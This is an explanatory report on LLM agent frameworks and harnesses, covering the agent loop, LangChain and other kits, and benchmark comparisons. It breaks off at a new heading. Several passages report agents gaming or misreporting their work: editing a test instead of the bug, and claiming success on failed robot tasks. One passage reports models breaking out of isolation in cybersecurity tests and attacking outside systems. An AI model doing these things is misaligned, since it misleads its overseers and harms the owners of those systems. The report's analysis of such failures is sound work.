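# LLM Agents Defined in Code: How the Frameworks Work, What Can Be Inspected, and How They Fail

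## What an LLM agent framework is

An LLM agent framework is a software library for building programs in which a large language model (LLM) selects and triggers actions. An LLM is a neural network that takes text, called the prompt, and produces more text. Training sets its internal parameters, called weights, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. Because a model only produces text, it cannot open a file, send an email or run a program by itself. An agent combines a model with software that runs it in a loop, carries out the actions its output describes, and adds the results to the next prompt. Two well-known agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which both write and repair software.

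Much of an agent is therefore ordinary code that people can read, test and build limits into before it runs. The rest of its behaviour comes from the model's weights, which nobody can read the way they read code. The main question about agents defined in code is how much of their behaviour comes from the code and how much from the weights.

### From text to action

One example is a small agent that fixes bugs in a web shop. A file called `report.txt` contains a customer's complaint that a 100% discount code crashes the checkout. The developer has written one function that reads a file, one that edits a file and one that runs a test. These functions are tools, meaning that the model can trigger them.

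The program first builds a prompt from standing instructions (fix the bug, change as little as possible, run the test before finishing), a description of each tool, and the task. The model returns a few lines of structured text, usually in a format called JSON, containing the name of the file-reading tool and the argument `report.txt`. Engineers call this text a tool call, although no tool has run yet. The program parses the text, runs the function with that name, adds the file's contents (the customer's complaint) to the prompt, and sends the prompt back to the model. The next output might be a call to read `price.py`, the file that computes totals, and the one after that might contain a replacement for a faulty line, which the program writes to disk. The model then returns a call to run the test. If the test fails, the program adds the error message to the prompt and the loop continues.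 The program stops when the model returns a plain sentence with no tool call.

The model retains nothing between these calls, so the program resends the record of the work so far each time. *How to think about agent frameworks*, an essay from LangChain, the company behind one of the oldest frameworks, reduces an agent of this kind to three settings: the model, the instructions and the tools. The same loop could book flights if it were given different instructions and tools.

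### Harness, scaffold and framework

The harness is all the software around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026), gives the equation "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness" and explains the term by analogy with a horse's harness, which lets people use the horse's strength. *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of systems in which agents work through code (Fu, Wei et al., 2026), defines the harness more fully as the software layer that gives a model tools, memory and sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), checks its output, limits its permissions, runs the loop and returns results. This layer turns a model without memory into an agent that can keep working on a long task.

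Many papers call the same thing a scaffold. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) reports that some authors use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before the model runs, such as the prompt and the tool descriptions, and "harness" for the program that then executes it. Gertler and colleagues drop the distinction because a running agent keeps rebuilding its own prompt and tool list, and a reader can treat the two words as synonyms. Their definition of the harness excludes the model's weights, the training data and whatever the agent works on (in the example, the web shop's code). They concede that the boundary is blurred, since developers train models with particular harnesses and the weights then partly reflect the harness.

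Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components, and the bug-fixing agent has a crude version of five:

- orchestration, which is the loop and its stopping rule
- context and memory, here just the growing prompt
- tool interfaces
- "operational knowledge", meaning the standing instructions
- verification, which is the test

It lacks the other three: a sandbox, a rule about which edits need a person's approval, and a way to resume after a crash. The scheme is based on evidence from coding agents, and its use elsewhere is proposed as a hypothesis.

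The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Mobile, a programming benchmark. That is about one task against six, and the computing budgets weren't matched, so the sixfold ratio is weak evidence. They also cite a better-controlled comparison that kept the model and tasks fixed and changed only a package of harness settings, where complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169.

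A framework is a reusable library for building harnesses. In the current LangChain library, a developer can call a single function, `create_agent`, with a model name, a list of tools and a prompt (Runkle, 2026, *Deep Agents vs LangChain vs LangGraph*). The library contains the loop. Frameworks typically also include code that is tedious to write well, which saves the state of a run, pauses for human approval, retries after a failure, and records each step in a trace (the stored record of a run).

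Ready-made agent classes are convenient, but they make it harder to know what the agent does. They tend to accumulate settings, and a developer who wants to see exactly what text reaches the model has to dig through the library's source. LangChain makes this complaint in its essay and includes its own early products in it. The company also sells the lower-level alternative, so it has an interest in the argument. But Anthropic, in a passage the essay quotes, similarly says that wrong assumptions about a framework's hidden code are a common source of customer error.

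The line between frameworks and harnesses is not firm. In *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, LangChain's founder proposed a distinction: a framework supplies building blocks, a runtime executes them reliably, and a harness comes ready to use (Chase, 2025). Chase admitted to "murkiness and overlap". LangChain's documentation lists OpenAI's Agents SDK (software development kit) as a framework and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK as a harness, but OpenAI now advertises a harness as the core of its SDK.

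Developers also use frameworks to build workflows, in which the program fixes the order of steps and the model only carries out some of them. Runkle's example is a system that processes rental applications for a landlord. A model extracts income, credit and rental history from each form. Fixed code then scores the applicant and approves or rejects the application, or passes it to a person if it is borderline. The model has no tools and affects what happens next only through the data it extracts. In the bug-fixing agent, by contrast, each model output determines the next step. Many real systems combine workflows and agents, and developers disagree about how much of each to use.

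### Four places where behaviour is written

The bug-fixing agent might change the test instead of the faulty line, so that the test passes but the checkout still crashes. Someone who wants to find the cause or prevent a repeat can look in four places.

The tendency to take that shortcut may be stored in the model's weights, along with the ability to find a faulty line. The model's developer produces the weights by training, and outsiders can obtain them only if the developer publishes them. Even then, outsiders get billions of numbers rather than rules they can read.

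The natural-language instructions are easier to examine. They include the standing part of the prompt, files of project conventions, and skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it needs them. The agent's developer and users write most of this text, and outsiders can read whatever those people publish. An instruction such as "do not change existing tests" belongs here. Gertler and colleagues state that this kind of guidance is not an enforced rule, and that mandatory checks must not be left to the model's discretion.

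The developers of the framework and the agent write the harness code. Outsiders can read it if it is open source, but usually cannot if it belongs to a closed product or a hosted service. In harness code, a ban on editing tests can be a few lines in the file-editing function that reject any path in the test folder. Those lines run on every call to that function, whatever the model outputs. A reader can check them without knowing anything about the model, but they block only edits made through that function.

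Finally, there is the code that the model generates while the agent runs. Before repairing `price.py`, for example, the agent might write a test that applies a 100% discount and reproduces the crash. Nobody can read this code before the run, and outsiders can read it afterwards only if the operator shares the trace or the files the agent left behind.

Fu and colleagues divide agent systems into three parts. "Model-internal capabilities", such as reasoning, perception and planning, correspond to the weights. "System-provided harness infrastructure" is roughly the harness code, and covers the predefined tools, sandboxes, permission limits and workflows. "Agent-initiated code artifacts" are programs that agents create, run, revise and keep during a task, including tests and temporary tools. Fu and colleagues consider this third part underexplored.

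The scheme has no separate category for natural-language instructions, which would presumably fall under infrastructure. That is reasonable for a survey about code, but it hides how much more reliable the lines that reject the edit are than the sentence about tests, even though both have the same purpose. Skills don't fit a single category either. Fu and colleagues list them among the things agents create, while Runkle shows a developer supplying a folder of them in advance, so a skill's category depends on who wrote it.

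Fu and colleagues count configuration files, tool definitions and even execution logs as "code", but not the model's internal reasoning. A harness makes selected parts of an agent's work executable and open to inspection, but not the computation inside the model. LangChain, which sells a tool for recording traces, goes further in a headline on Chase's blog, *In the Loop*: "In software, the code documents the app. In AI, the traces do." That is about right when the question is why the agent picked `price.py`. It is too strong for the harness, where reading the code is enough to understand why an edit was rejected.

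The distinction between the four places can also blur over time, because some agents can edit their own instructions and harness code. The instructions and code a reader examined before a run may therefore differ from those the agent was using when it ended.

### How the frameworks developed

In October 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues published *ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models*, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. Harrison Chase released LangChain as a Python package the same month. According to LangChain's own history, the package began with a common interface to different models and "chains", which are fixed sequences of steps such as searching documents and then writing an answer. It had no agents until December 2022, when LangChain added general-purpose ones based on the ReAct pattern. The library parsed the model's JSON to determine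 which tool to run until OpenAI, and then other model makers, built tool calls into their interfaces.

AutoGPT made the idea widely known. Toran Bruce Richards released it on March 30, 2023, shortly after OpenAI's GPT-4 came out. A user typed in a goal, and the program had the model split it into sub-tasks and work through them using web searches and files. AutoGPT became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it also became known for repeating one sub-task endlessly, with a paid model call at every step. Only part of the weakness came from the models of the time. Gertler and colleagues cite a later result in which GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a benchmark called CORE-Bench when run in a harness made for those tasks, and 6.7% under AutoGPT.

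Other libraries gave developers more structure. AutoGen, from Microsoft Research and two American universities, let developers combine several agents that exchange messages. Wang (2024), one of its creators, described it as a programming framework for agents, as PyTorch is for deep learning, and recalled that the team had moved it into its own repository in October 2023. LangGraph followed in early 2024 (LangChain's own pages give both January and February). In LangGraph, a developer defines the program as a graph, whose nodes are units of work and whose edges determine which node runs next. Both are plain Python or TypeScript functions. An edge can be fixed or depend on the model's latest output.

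LangChain built LangGraph because developers wanted exact control over their agents' flow, which the older chains and agent classes did not give them. LangChain deprecated most of those chains and classes in October 2024. A year later, LangChain 1.0 replaced them all with a single agent abstraction that runs on LangGraph. The old ReAct function is still available in the `langchain-classic` package, and its reference page still cites the 2022 ReAct paper.

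By then, the companies that train the models were publishing their own kits. OpenAI released its Agents SDK in March 2025 to replace Swarm, a research project. The programmer Simon Willison noted at the time, in *OpenAI Agents SDK*, that an "agent" in that library is just a class that combines a model with a system prompt and some tools. Finished products also influenced the libraries. LangChain's Deep Agents, a ready-made harness with file storage, memory and subordinate agents, dates from July 2025, and Runkle names Claude Code and Manus, another agent product, as its inspiration.

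*The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (OpenAI, 2026) describes trade-offs among three approaches to building agents. In OpenAI's view, frameworks that work with any model are flexible but do not use the strongest models fully; model makers' kits are closer to the model but often give developers too little view of the harness; and hosted agent services are simple to deploy but restrict where the agent runs and how it reaches sensitive data. OpenAI was announcing a product that it presented as the remedy, though its point about visibility is a criticism of its own kind of product.

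### The main frameworks in late 2026

Microsoft has done the most to merge agent tools. Its documentation describes Agent Framework as the direct successor to AutoGen and Semantic Kernel (an older library for business software), built by the same teams. Microsoft (2026) announced version 1.0 on April 3, with a preview feature that runs Claude Code or GitHub Copilot as a harness inside a larger workflow. A developer who uses this feature may be able to read all of the workflow's code and still know little about how the harness works.

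| Project | Maker | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | LangChain | Current; version 1.0 in October 2025 |
| LangGraph | LangChain | Current; runs underneath LangChain and Deep Agents |
| Deep Agents | LangChain | Current; the company's suggested starting point |
| Agent Framework | Microsoft | Current; version 1.0 in April 2026 |
| AutoGen | Microsoft | No new features; succeeded by Agent Framework |
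| Semantic Kernel | Microsoft | No new features; succeeded by Agent Framework |
| Agents SDK | OpenAI | Current; new harness and sandbox support in April 2026 |
| Swarm | OpenAI | Replaced by the Agents SDK in March 2025 |
| Agent Builder | OpenAI | Deprecated in June 2026; shutdown date November 30, 2026 |
| Agent Development Kit | Google | Current; version 2.0 since May 2026 |
| Claude Agent SDK | Anthropic | Current; runs only on Claude models |

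LangChain's list of frameworks from early 2026 also includes CrewAI and LlamaIndex. In the newsletter *LangChain DeepAgents introduction*, rickhigh's main contrast between Anthropic's kit and Deep Agents is that the kit works only with Claude models, while Deep Agents accepts any model. Agent Builder was a visual editor for assembling agents, and OpenAI directs its users to the Agents SDK or a ChatGPT feature on its *Deprecations* page.

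This turnover affects what a reader can learn from an agent's code, because much of the behaviour depends on the version of the underlying library. Google moved its kit from a hierarchy of agents to a graph-based engine in version 2.0 and warned developers of breaking changes. When Microsoft retired AutoGen, it promised that AutoGen and Semantic Kernel would still get bug fixes and security patches, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. The later README of Microsoft's *AutoGen* describes the library as "community managed going forward", so it is less clear who would fix a newly found flaw in the agents that still run on it.

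## The agent loop, step by step

The loop that turns a model into an agent can be very short. A minimal published example is mini-swe-agent, a bug-fixing agent from the Princeton and Stanford researchers behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. On its project page, *Nano SWE Agent*, they put the class that contains the loop at about 100 lines of Python. The agent's only tool is bash, the standard command line on Linux. Stripped to its core, the loop looks like this:

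```
history = [instructions, task]
for step in range(max_steps):
    reply = model(history)
    history.append(reply)
    command = find_command(reply)
    if command == "exit":
        break
    result = run_in_shell(command)
    history.append(result)
```

The sketch follows *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, a tutorial by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues that explains the design of mini-swe-agent. The sketch adds a step limit.

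### One turn

Suppose this agent gets the discount bug from the web shop. On the first pass, `history` contains only the standing instructions and the task, and the harness sends both to the model. In the tutorial, the instructions require the model to put each command in a specially labelled block. The model might reply with a sentence about checking the customer's complaint, followed by a block containing `cat report.txt`, which prints the file.

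The harness adds the whole reply to the history and extracts the command with a simple pattern match. Only the command has any effect outside the conversation, but the rest of the reply stays in the history and can influence later replies. If the reply contains no command or more than one, the fuller version of the tutorial's code adds an error message with an instruction to give exactly one, then continues the loop. Other harnesses parse JSON tool calls or run longer programs at this point, but the rest of the loop is the same.

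Each command then runs in a fresh shell, so changing folder in one command has no effect on the next. Lieret and colleagues found this less limiting than it sounds, and suspect that models may do better with less hidden state to keep track of. Using fresh shells also makes isolation easy to add, because a developer can replace the function that starts a local process with one that runs the command in a Docker container (a common kind of sandbox). The tutorial's code stops any command still running after 30 seconds.

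Finally, the harness appends the command's output to the history, and the next pass sends the whole history to the model again. The harness appends error messages too. For example, if the model opens an interactive text editor, which would wait forever for a keypress, the harness stops the command at the time limit and appends the error message. The model can then try something else.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a similar session in the Claude Agent SDK. The model runs the failing tests in its first turn, reads the code in its second, and edits the code and reruns the tests in its third, so one turn can include several tool calls. The SDK can run read-only tools in parallel, but it runs tools that change files one at a time to avoid conflicts. When a permission rule blocks a call, the model receives the rejection as the tool's result.

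More elaborate harnesses add stages to a turn. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, begins each step by checking for actions that were awaiting confirmation. If it finds any, it executes them and ends the step. Other stages shorten the history and analyse proposed actions for safety.

### When the loop stops

The sketch stops when the model issues `exit` or when the steps run out. In Anthropic's SDK, the loop usually stops when the model replies without a tool call. The `exit` command and the reply without a tool call both come from the model, so its weights largely determine when the work counts as finished, unless the harness adds a limit or a check. The SDK can cap the number of tool-using turns and the money spent, but by default it caps neither. Anthropic recommends a budget for agents in production. A cap that is too low can stop the agent before it has done the work. With a limit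 of two tool-using turns, the session above would have ended before the edit.

When a run ends normally, the SDK labels the result `success`. This means the model stopped calling tools, but the web shop's checkout might still crash. A developer can attach code that checks the result when the agent finishes, for example by rerunning the discount test.

Such checks matter because models often misjudge their own results. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents controlled a simulated two-armed robot by calling its functions directly or writing programs that did so. Each agent was supposed to call `done` and state whether it had succeeded, and a hidden checker compared that statement with the physical outcome. Claude Opus 5, running in the benchmark's own harness, failed 38 of 75 attempts and claimed success in 13 of those failures. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's command-line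 tool, Codex CLI, failed 20 and claimed success in three.

A run can also end without a report from the agent because it hits a hard limit. In 11 of Opus 5's 38 failures, the agent ran out of tool calls or simulated time before making any claim. The same thing happened in one successful attempt, where the robot had done the task but the agent never reported it.

### How 13 coding agents build the loop

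Most harnesses contain much more than this loop. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) compared 13 open-source coding agents by reading their source code, each at a fixed version so that others could check the same lines. From 22 candidates, Rombaut kept architecturally distinct agents that had readable code and were built specifically for programming. This excluded Claude Code, whose core ships in compiled form, and closed products such as Cursor, an AI code editor. Rombaut included mini-swe-agent as a deliberately minimal baseline.

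The comparison covers 12 dimensions, from loop structure to memory handling. Rombaut worked alone but with substantial help from LLM coding assistants, and later rechecked 296 claims against the code. Of these, 267 held up, 19 needed correcting (mostly line numbers) and 10 were acceptable simplifications. The study includes no performance tests, so it can't show which designs work best.

Rombaut found five basic patterns, or "loop primitives":

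- ReAct, the cycle of reasoning, action and result described above
- generate-test-repair, in which the harness tests an edit and sends any errors back to the model
- plan-execute, in which the model writes a plan before carrying it out
- multi-attempt retry, in which the harness starts the task again after a failed or doubtful attempt
- tree search, in which the harness explores several alternative next steps and chooses which to pursue

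Eleven of the 13 agents combine several of these. The closest to exceptions are mini-swe-agent, which uses only ReAct, and Agentless, which runs a fixed series of scripts with no agent loop. SWE-agent, the larger predecessor of mini-swe-agent, can make several complete attempts at a task, each with its own ReAct loop, and then use a reviewer model to pick the best one.

In Moatless Tools, the same single-step agent can be configured to run in an ordinary loop or inside a tree search that scores each step from −100 to +100 and passes the scores back to earlier steps. Readers can therefore learn little about an agent's control flow from the label "ReAct agent". They can't even tell from it who picks the next step, which Rombaut treats as a separate dimension.

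Branching also requires a way to return to an earlier state. DARS-Agent, another tree-search agent, resets its Docker container and replays every command up to the branching point, which is slow when that point is deep in the tree. Moatless Tools avoids the replay by tracking file changes in memory.

The number of tools ranges from 0 in Aider to 37 action types in Moatless Tools, of which about 15 are available in a typical session. Aider needs none because the user selects the files and the model writes its edits as text that the harness parses. Having fewer tools doesn't necessarily mean an agent can do less. Every agent in which the model controls the exploration can read, search, edit and execute code, and mini-swe-agent does all four through bash. A narrow file-reading tool is easier to assess in advance than a general shell, whose possible effects depend mostly on the sandbox.

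Rombaut found that when Agentless runs on Anthropic's models, it offers an editing tool that always returns a message saying the file was successfully edited. The harness actually collects the requested edits and applies them later, using the tool call only to get the output in a convenient format. The model has no other source of information about the file, so the message can mislead it, as well as anyone who reads the trace and takes the message literally.

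### What the harness keeps

Since the model retains nothing between calls, the harness has to store the state of the run. mini-swe-agent keeps one list of messages and sends the whole list with every call, so the stored record matches what the model receives. Its developers consider this very helpful for debugging. SWE-agent, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI also keep the full list, but they send the model a filtered version. To find out why one of these agents changed a test, an investigator would need to reconstruct the filtered prompt for that call, because the full list may contain warnings the model never received.

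When Aider summarises old messages, it replaces the originals in its working list with the summary. OpenHands instead stores each event permanently and inserts markers that determine which events to leave out of the prompt, so developers can replay a session even after the prompt has been heavily shortened.

A single list does not suit every control flow. Prometheus, which uses LangGraph, keeps a separate message list for each node of its graph and clears some of them before a retry. The tree-search agents store a tree of steps. Agentless has no conversation to store and passes results between stages in files on disk.

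Rombaut uses "memory" to mean information that survives from one session to the next. Five of the 13 agents have none, and four of those five exist mainly for benchmarks, where each task should start fresh. Cline and Gemini CLI let the model write rules or notes to a file, which the harness loads into later prompts. In Codex CLI, a background process uses one model to extract memories from past sessions and a second to consolidate them. An agent with memory can behave differently on the same task with the same code and weights, so anyone reproducing its behaviour also needs the memory files.

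### The cost of a growing history

Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each step adds *k* tokens to the history. The model reads *k* tokens at the first step, 2*k* at the second and *nk* at step *n*, so the total over *n* steps is

*k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *k* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the prompt, a 50-step run sends 2,000 × 1,275, or 2.55 million tokens in total, even though the last prompt is only 100,000 tokens long. Doubling the steps to 100 would raise the total to 10.1 million, nearly four times as much. These totals exclude standing instructions and tool descriptions. If those took up 10,000 tokens, resending them 50 times would add another 500,000.

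Real steps vary in size, and a single large file can add thousands of tokens. Rombaut cites Fan and colleagues (2025), who called this growth the "token snowball" and found that failed attempts used up to four times the resources of successful ones. A stuck agent takes its extra steps at the end of the run, when each step uses the most tokens.

Caching makes reprocessing the history cheaper. If a prompt begins with the same text as the previous one, many model providers can reuse their earlier processing of that text. In the 50-step example, perfect caching would leave 100,000 tokens at full price and the other 2.45 million at a reduced rate. But the whole history still has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once.

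Providers can reuse the processing only up to the first difference between the two prompts. A harness that only appends to its history keeps this benefit, which is why Lyu and colleagues' harness appends text. If a harness deletes an old message, the provider must process everything after that point again. SWE-agent therefore has a setting to drop old tool results in batches instead of at every step.

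### Shortening the history

Rombaut counted seven ways to keep an agent's history within the context window. Some prevent the history from growing too long, and others compress it afterwards.

| Strategy | Example | What happens to older material |
|---|---|---|
| None | mini-swe-agent | It all stays, and the run crashes if it no longer fits |
| Truncation by rule | SWE-agent | The first and the latest tool results stay; the harness omits those between |
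| Separate histories | Prometheus | Each stage has its own list, and some lists start afresh on a retry |
| Selection within a budget | Moatless Tools | The harness includes the newest material first and can substitute summaries for the rest |
| Summary at a threshold | Aider, OpenHands, Codex CLI | A model condenses it once the history reaches a set length |
| Summary with a check | Gemini CLI | A further model call looks for important information missing from the summary |
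| Summary on request | Cline | The model can call a tool that condenses it |

Some agents combine these methods. OpenCode first replaces old tool outputs with short markers, leaving the most recent 40,000 tokens of output intact. It then asks a model for a summary.

Summaries can greatly reduce the number of tokens the model reads. If the harness in the 50-step example replaced its history with a 2,000-token summary after every tenth step, the model would read 630,000 tokens for the steps and another 86,000 to produce the four summaries, for a total of about 0.72 million instead of 2.55 million. The total would also grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps rather than its square. After each summary, though, little of the cache can be reused, because the new prompt differs from the old one almost from the start.

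Summarising also loses detail. The customer's complaint in the web shop might shrink from "a 100% discount code crashes the checkout" to "a discount bug", leaving the model without the number it needs to reproduce the crash. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in compaction, its term for this kind of summarising. If a user wrote "do not change existing tests" only in the first message, the agent could lose that rule halfway through the task.

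Anthropic's remedy is to put lasting rules in a project file, `CLAUDE.md`, which the SDK adds to every request. The rules then stay in the prompt, but they are still instructions, not enforced checks.

The SDK marks where compaction took place in its message stream, and developers can add code that saves the full transcript beforehand. Investigators can then consult that transcript later, but the model still continues from the summary.

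Harnesses can also give a subtask to a subordinate agent with a fresh history. In Anthropic's SDK, only the subordinate's final answer returns to the main agent. This keeps the main agent's history short, but the main agent doesn't receive the steps behind the answer, so it has little to check the answer against.

### The same model in different harnesses

The clearest way to measure a harness's effect is to keep the model and the tasks fixed. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 combinations of model and harness on 50 tasks from the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Each agent received a product description, often with a visual design, and had to change a codebase of about 500,000 lines. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 12% of the tasks in Cursor, 8% in Claude Code, 4% in Codex and 2% in the open-source OpenCode. Tian and colleagues emphasise the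 sixfold gap between the highest and lowest of these scores and conclude that the harness matters as much as the model.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. The gap is one success against six, and if chance alone had divided those seven successes between the two harnesses, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. When Tian and colleagues ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code three times, it scored 6%, 8% and 6%, so a single run can easily be off by a task. The sixfold gap is also one of the largest in the study. By contrast, GLM-4.6 scored between 8% and 12% in the three harnesses that ran it.

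The ranking of the harnesses also changes with the model. GPT-5.1 completed three tasks in OpenCode, one in Cursor and none in Codex, which contradicts the claim that the commercial harnesses consistently did better. One weakness of the tests is that they check only the text of the proposed changes, without compiling or running the app.

The 449 individual tests give better evidence of some real difference. Opus 4.5 passed 28.1% of them in Cursor and 12.0% in OpenCode. Tests from the same task are not independent, so this isn't equivalent to 449 separate trials, but the difference is harder to dismiss than a gap of five tasks. OpenCode with Opus 4.5 cost $9.33 a task, against $3.50 in Cursor, so lower spending doesn't explain its worse result, although it ran for about half as long.

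CodeActionBench found a much smaller gap in September 2026. Lyu and colleagues gave each configuration three attempts at each of 25 robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 37 of 75 attempts (49.3%) in the benchmark's own harness and 34 of 75 (45.3%) in Claude Code. A difference of three attempts could easily be due to chance. But the success rates don't show that the model solved 19 different tasks at least once in the benchmark's harness and only 14 in Claude Code.

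The gap in that comparison may be smaller partly because the two harnesses had more in common than Cursor and OpenCode do. Both controlled the robot through the same functions, with the same limits on tool calls and time. Changing the model had a much larger effect. Across seven models in the benchmark's own harness, success rates ranged from 2.7% to 49.3%. The top score was 73.3%, from GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI, but no other configuration used that model or that harness, so their effects can't be separated.

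The strongest evidence for a large effect is still a result that Gertler and colleagues cite, in which complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The average share of previously failing tests that the agent fixed also rose, from 28% to 49%. A gap of 29 tasks is unlikely to be chance. However, the settings changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. The tasks also came from a group chosen for tight context limits, and harness changes may help most when the history has little room.

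A harness can also improve results by spending more. In another case that Gertler and colleagues describe, a model running as a single agent produced a broken game in 20 minutes for $9. The same model produced a working game in a fuller harness with several agents, in six hours for $200. Without a $200 run of the single agent, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the harness's design.

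Prompt wording also affects results, even when the harness code and the model stay the same. Tian and colleagues tried 12 prompts with GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, and the number of completed tasks ranged from two to five. Longer, more detailed prompts generally did worse, though the differences are only a few tasks. Rombaut cites a narrower experiment by Chen and colleagues (2026), which used a minimal harness. Instructions to write more or fewer tests changed the success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points.

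The developers of mini-swe-agent argue that better models have made much of the older machinery unnecessary. In 2024 they put a lot of work into special tools and interfaces for SWE-agent, but a year later they concluded that a useful agent could do without most of them. Their evidence is mini-swe-agent's score of 74% on SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro, which Lieret and colleagues put only a few percentage points below highly optimised agents. This shows that a very simple loop can perform well with a strong model, but not how much the same model would gain from a better harness.

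Task success may also understate the harness's effect on safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised outside systems. OpenAI then built a test of how often its models attack infrastructure they have no permission to touch. According to Gertler and colleagues, this tendency can fall more than 100-fold in OpenAI's preliminary experiments when the models run with a production harness and system prompt instead of the research setup. The figure applies to one evaluation, and because the harness and prompt changed together, it doesn't separate the effect of the code from that of the instructions.

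## Who chooses the next step, the program or the model

A harness can let the model choose every step, as the minimal loop does, or it can fix the whole sequence and call the model only for particular steps. Anyone can read a fixed sequence before the run, but has to read the trace afterwards to see which steps the model chose.

Because most real systems combine workflows with agents, LangChain prefers to ask how "agentic" a system is instead of putting it in one category.

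### From fixed pipelines to free loops

Of the 13 coding agents that Rombaut compared, Agentless gives the model the least control. Its ten stages are separate scripts, and the model never chooses which one runs next. The early stages narrow the search for the bug from files to classes and functions, and then to lines. The model then writes candidate patches independently of each other, 20 by default, and the program picks one by majority vote.

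This order is predictable, but it can't adapt. Each narrowing stage uses only what the previous one selected, and no stage can send the work back to an earlier one. If the model selects the web shop's shopping-cart file instead of `price.py`, every patch based on that selection will miss the faulty line. In the original Agentless paper, the system sampled four sets of locations and wrote ten patches for each, which gives some protection.

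AutoCodeRover fixes the order of its stages but lets the model make some choices within them. In the search stage, the model can choose among eight tools for up to 15 rounds. All eight only read or search code, so no tool call in this stage can change a file. In the patch stage, the model has no tools and writes a patch from what the search found.

Prometheus, built on LangGraph, arranges its stages as a graph and gives each node its own tools. The node that edits code has five file tools, while the node that verifies a fix can only run commands. The model chooses which of a node's tools to use, but code chooses the next node by checking recorded facts, such as whether an earlier node reproduced the bug.

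In nine of the 13 agents, including OpenHands, Codex CLI and mini-swe-agent, the model selects the tools and controls the exploration throughout. Aider is unusual because the user chooses which files the model receives. After each edit, Aider's program checks the code and returns any errors to the model, up to a set number of times.

Rombaut considers what drives the loop to be arguably the most fundamental difference between these designs. The categories are rough, however. For example, Moatless Tools is among the nine, but when it runs as a tree search, an algorithm picks which branch to extend and the model only picks actions within that branch.

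### How developers code the choice

Rombaut lists seven agents that use an ordinary `while` loop, although the paper's text gives the total as eight. Cline uses a function that handles one turn and then calls itself for the next, so each unfinished call stays in memory with its own variables. mini-swe-agent adds exceptions, Python's way of interrupting normal execution, to its `while` loop. The code raises one when the task is finished, a limit is exceeded or a reply is badly formatted, and the outer code then either stops or adds a message to the history and continues. Only Prometheus uses a compiled graph.

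These mechanisms don't determine how much the model can choose, since a developer can write even the basic agent loop as a graph, as LangChain does in its current library. But they do affect how easily other software can find out which step a run has reached. A `while` loop keeps its current position in the memory of a running process, so a crash erases it unless the developer has written code to save it. In a graph, every step has a name and the framework handles every transition, so the framework can save the position as data.

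LangGraph's nodes share a set of data called the state, which each of them can read and update, as LangChain's *Graph API* documentation explains. The core of a graph for the web shop bug could look like this:

```
def next_step(state):
    return END if state["test_passed"] else "edit"

graph.add_edge(START, "reproduce")
graph.add_edge("reproduce", "edit")
graph.add_edge("edit", "run_test")
graph.add_conditional_edges("run_test", next_step)
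```

The model might do all the work inside `edit`, but a run can't finish normally until the state records a passed test. A reader can tell this from these lines without knowing which model the agent uses. The model could still edit the test itself unless a restriction inside the `edit` node prevents it.

LangGraph runs the graph in "super-steps", each consisting of one node or several in parallel. If the developer attaches a component called a checkpointer, LangGraph saves the state and the name of the next node after each super-step. For a graph with two nodes in sequence, LangChain counts four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node. If the server fails during `run_test`, LangGraph can load the last checkpoint and restart at that node, without calling the model again to write the edit.

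Checkpoints also let developers examine and change a run. They can list the saved states, find the one where a wrong value first appeared, correct it and continue from there. LangGraph stores the correction as a new checkpoint and keeps the original. Developers can also start a second branch from an old checkpoint, for example to try a different edit.

Saved runs have some practical limits:

- LangGraph doesn't save its position inside a node. If a node issues a refund and then pauses for approval of an email, it starts from the top when it resumes and issues the refund again, unless the developer has guarded against that.
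- Replaying a run from a checkpoint repeats the later model calls, which may give different answers. A checkpoint shows what the state was, but a replay may not reproduce what the model did next.
- Even the most durable of the three saving modes can lose recent checkpoints in a crash.

Other designs can also be made resumable with more work. Codex CLI runs on a `while` loop, but it writes each session to a file and a database, and can resume or roll back a session.

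A drawing of a LangGraph graph can also omit routes that the code allows. This can happen when a node returns a `Command` that both updates the state and names the next node, but the developer hasn't declared the possible destinations. LangChain advises developers to declare them because LangGraph uses the declaration to draw the graph.

When control flow is written in code, a reader can find some mistakes without running a model. LangChain's *Workflows and agents* gives a small program twice, once as a graph and once as ordinary functions. In both versions, a model writes a joke and code checks it for a question mark or an exclamation mark. A joke with either mark passes in the graph version, but in the function version it fails and goes to the model for improvement. Anyone can find this contradiction by comparing a few lines, but until someone corrects it, one of the two programs will apply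 the wrong rule every time.

### The frameworks compared

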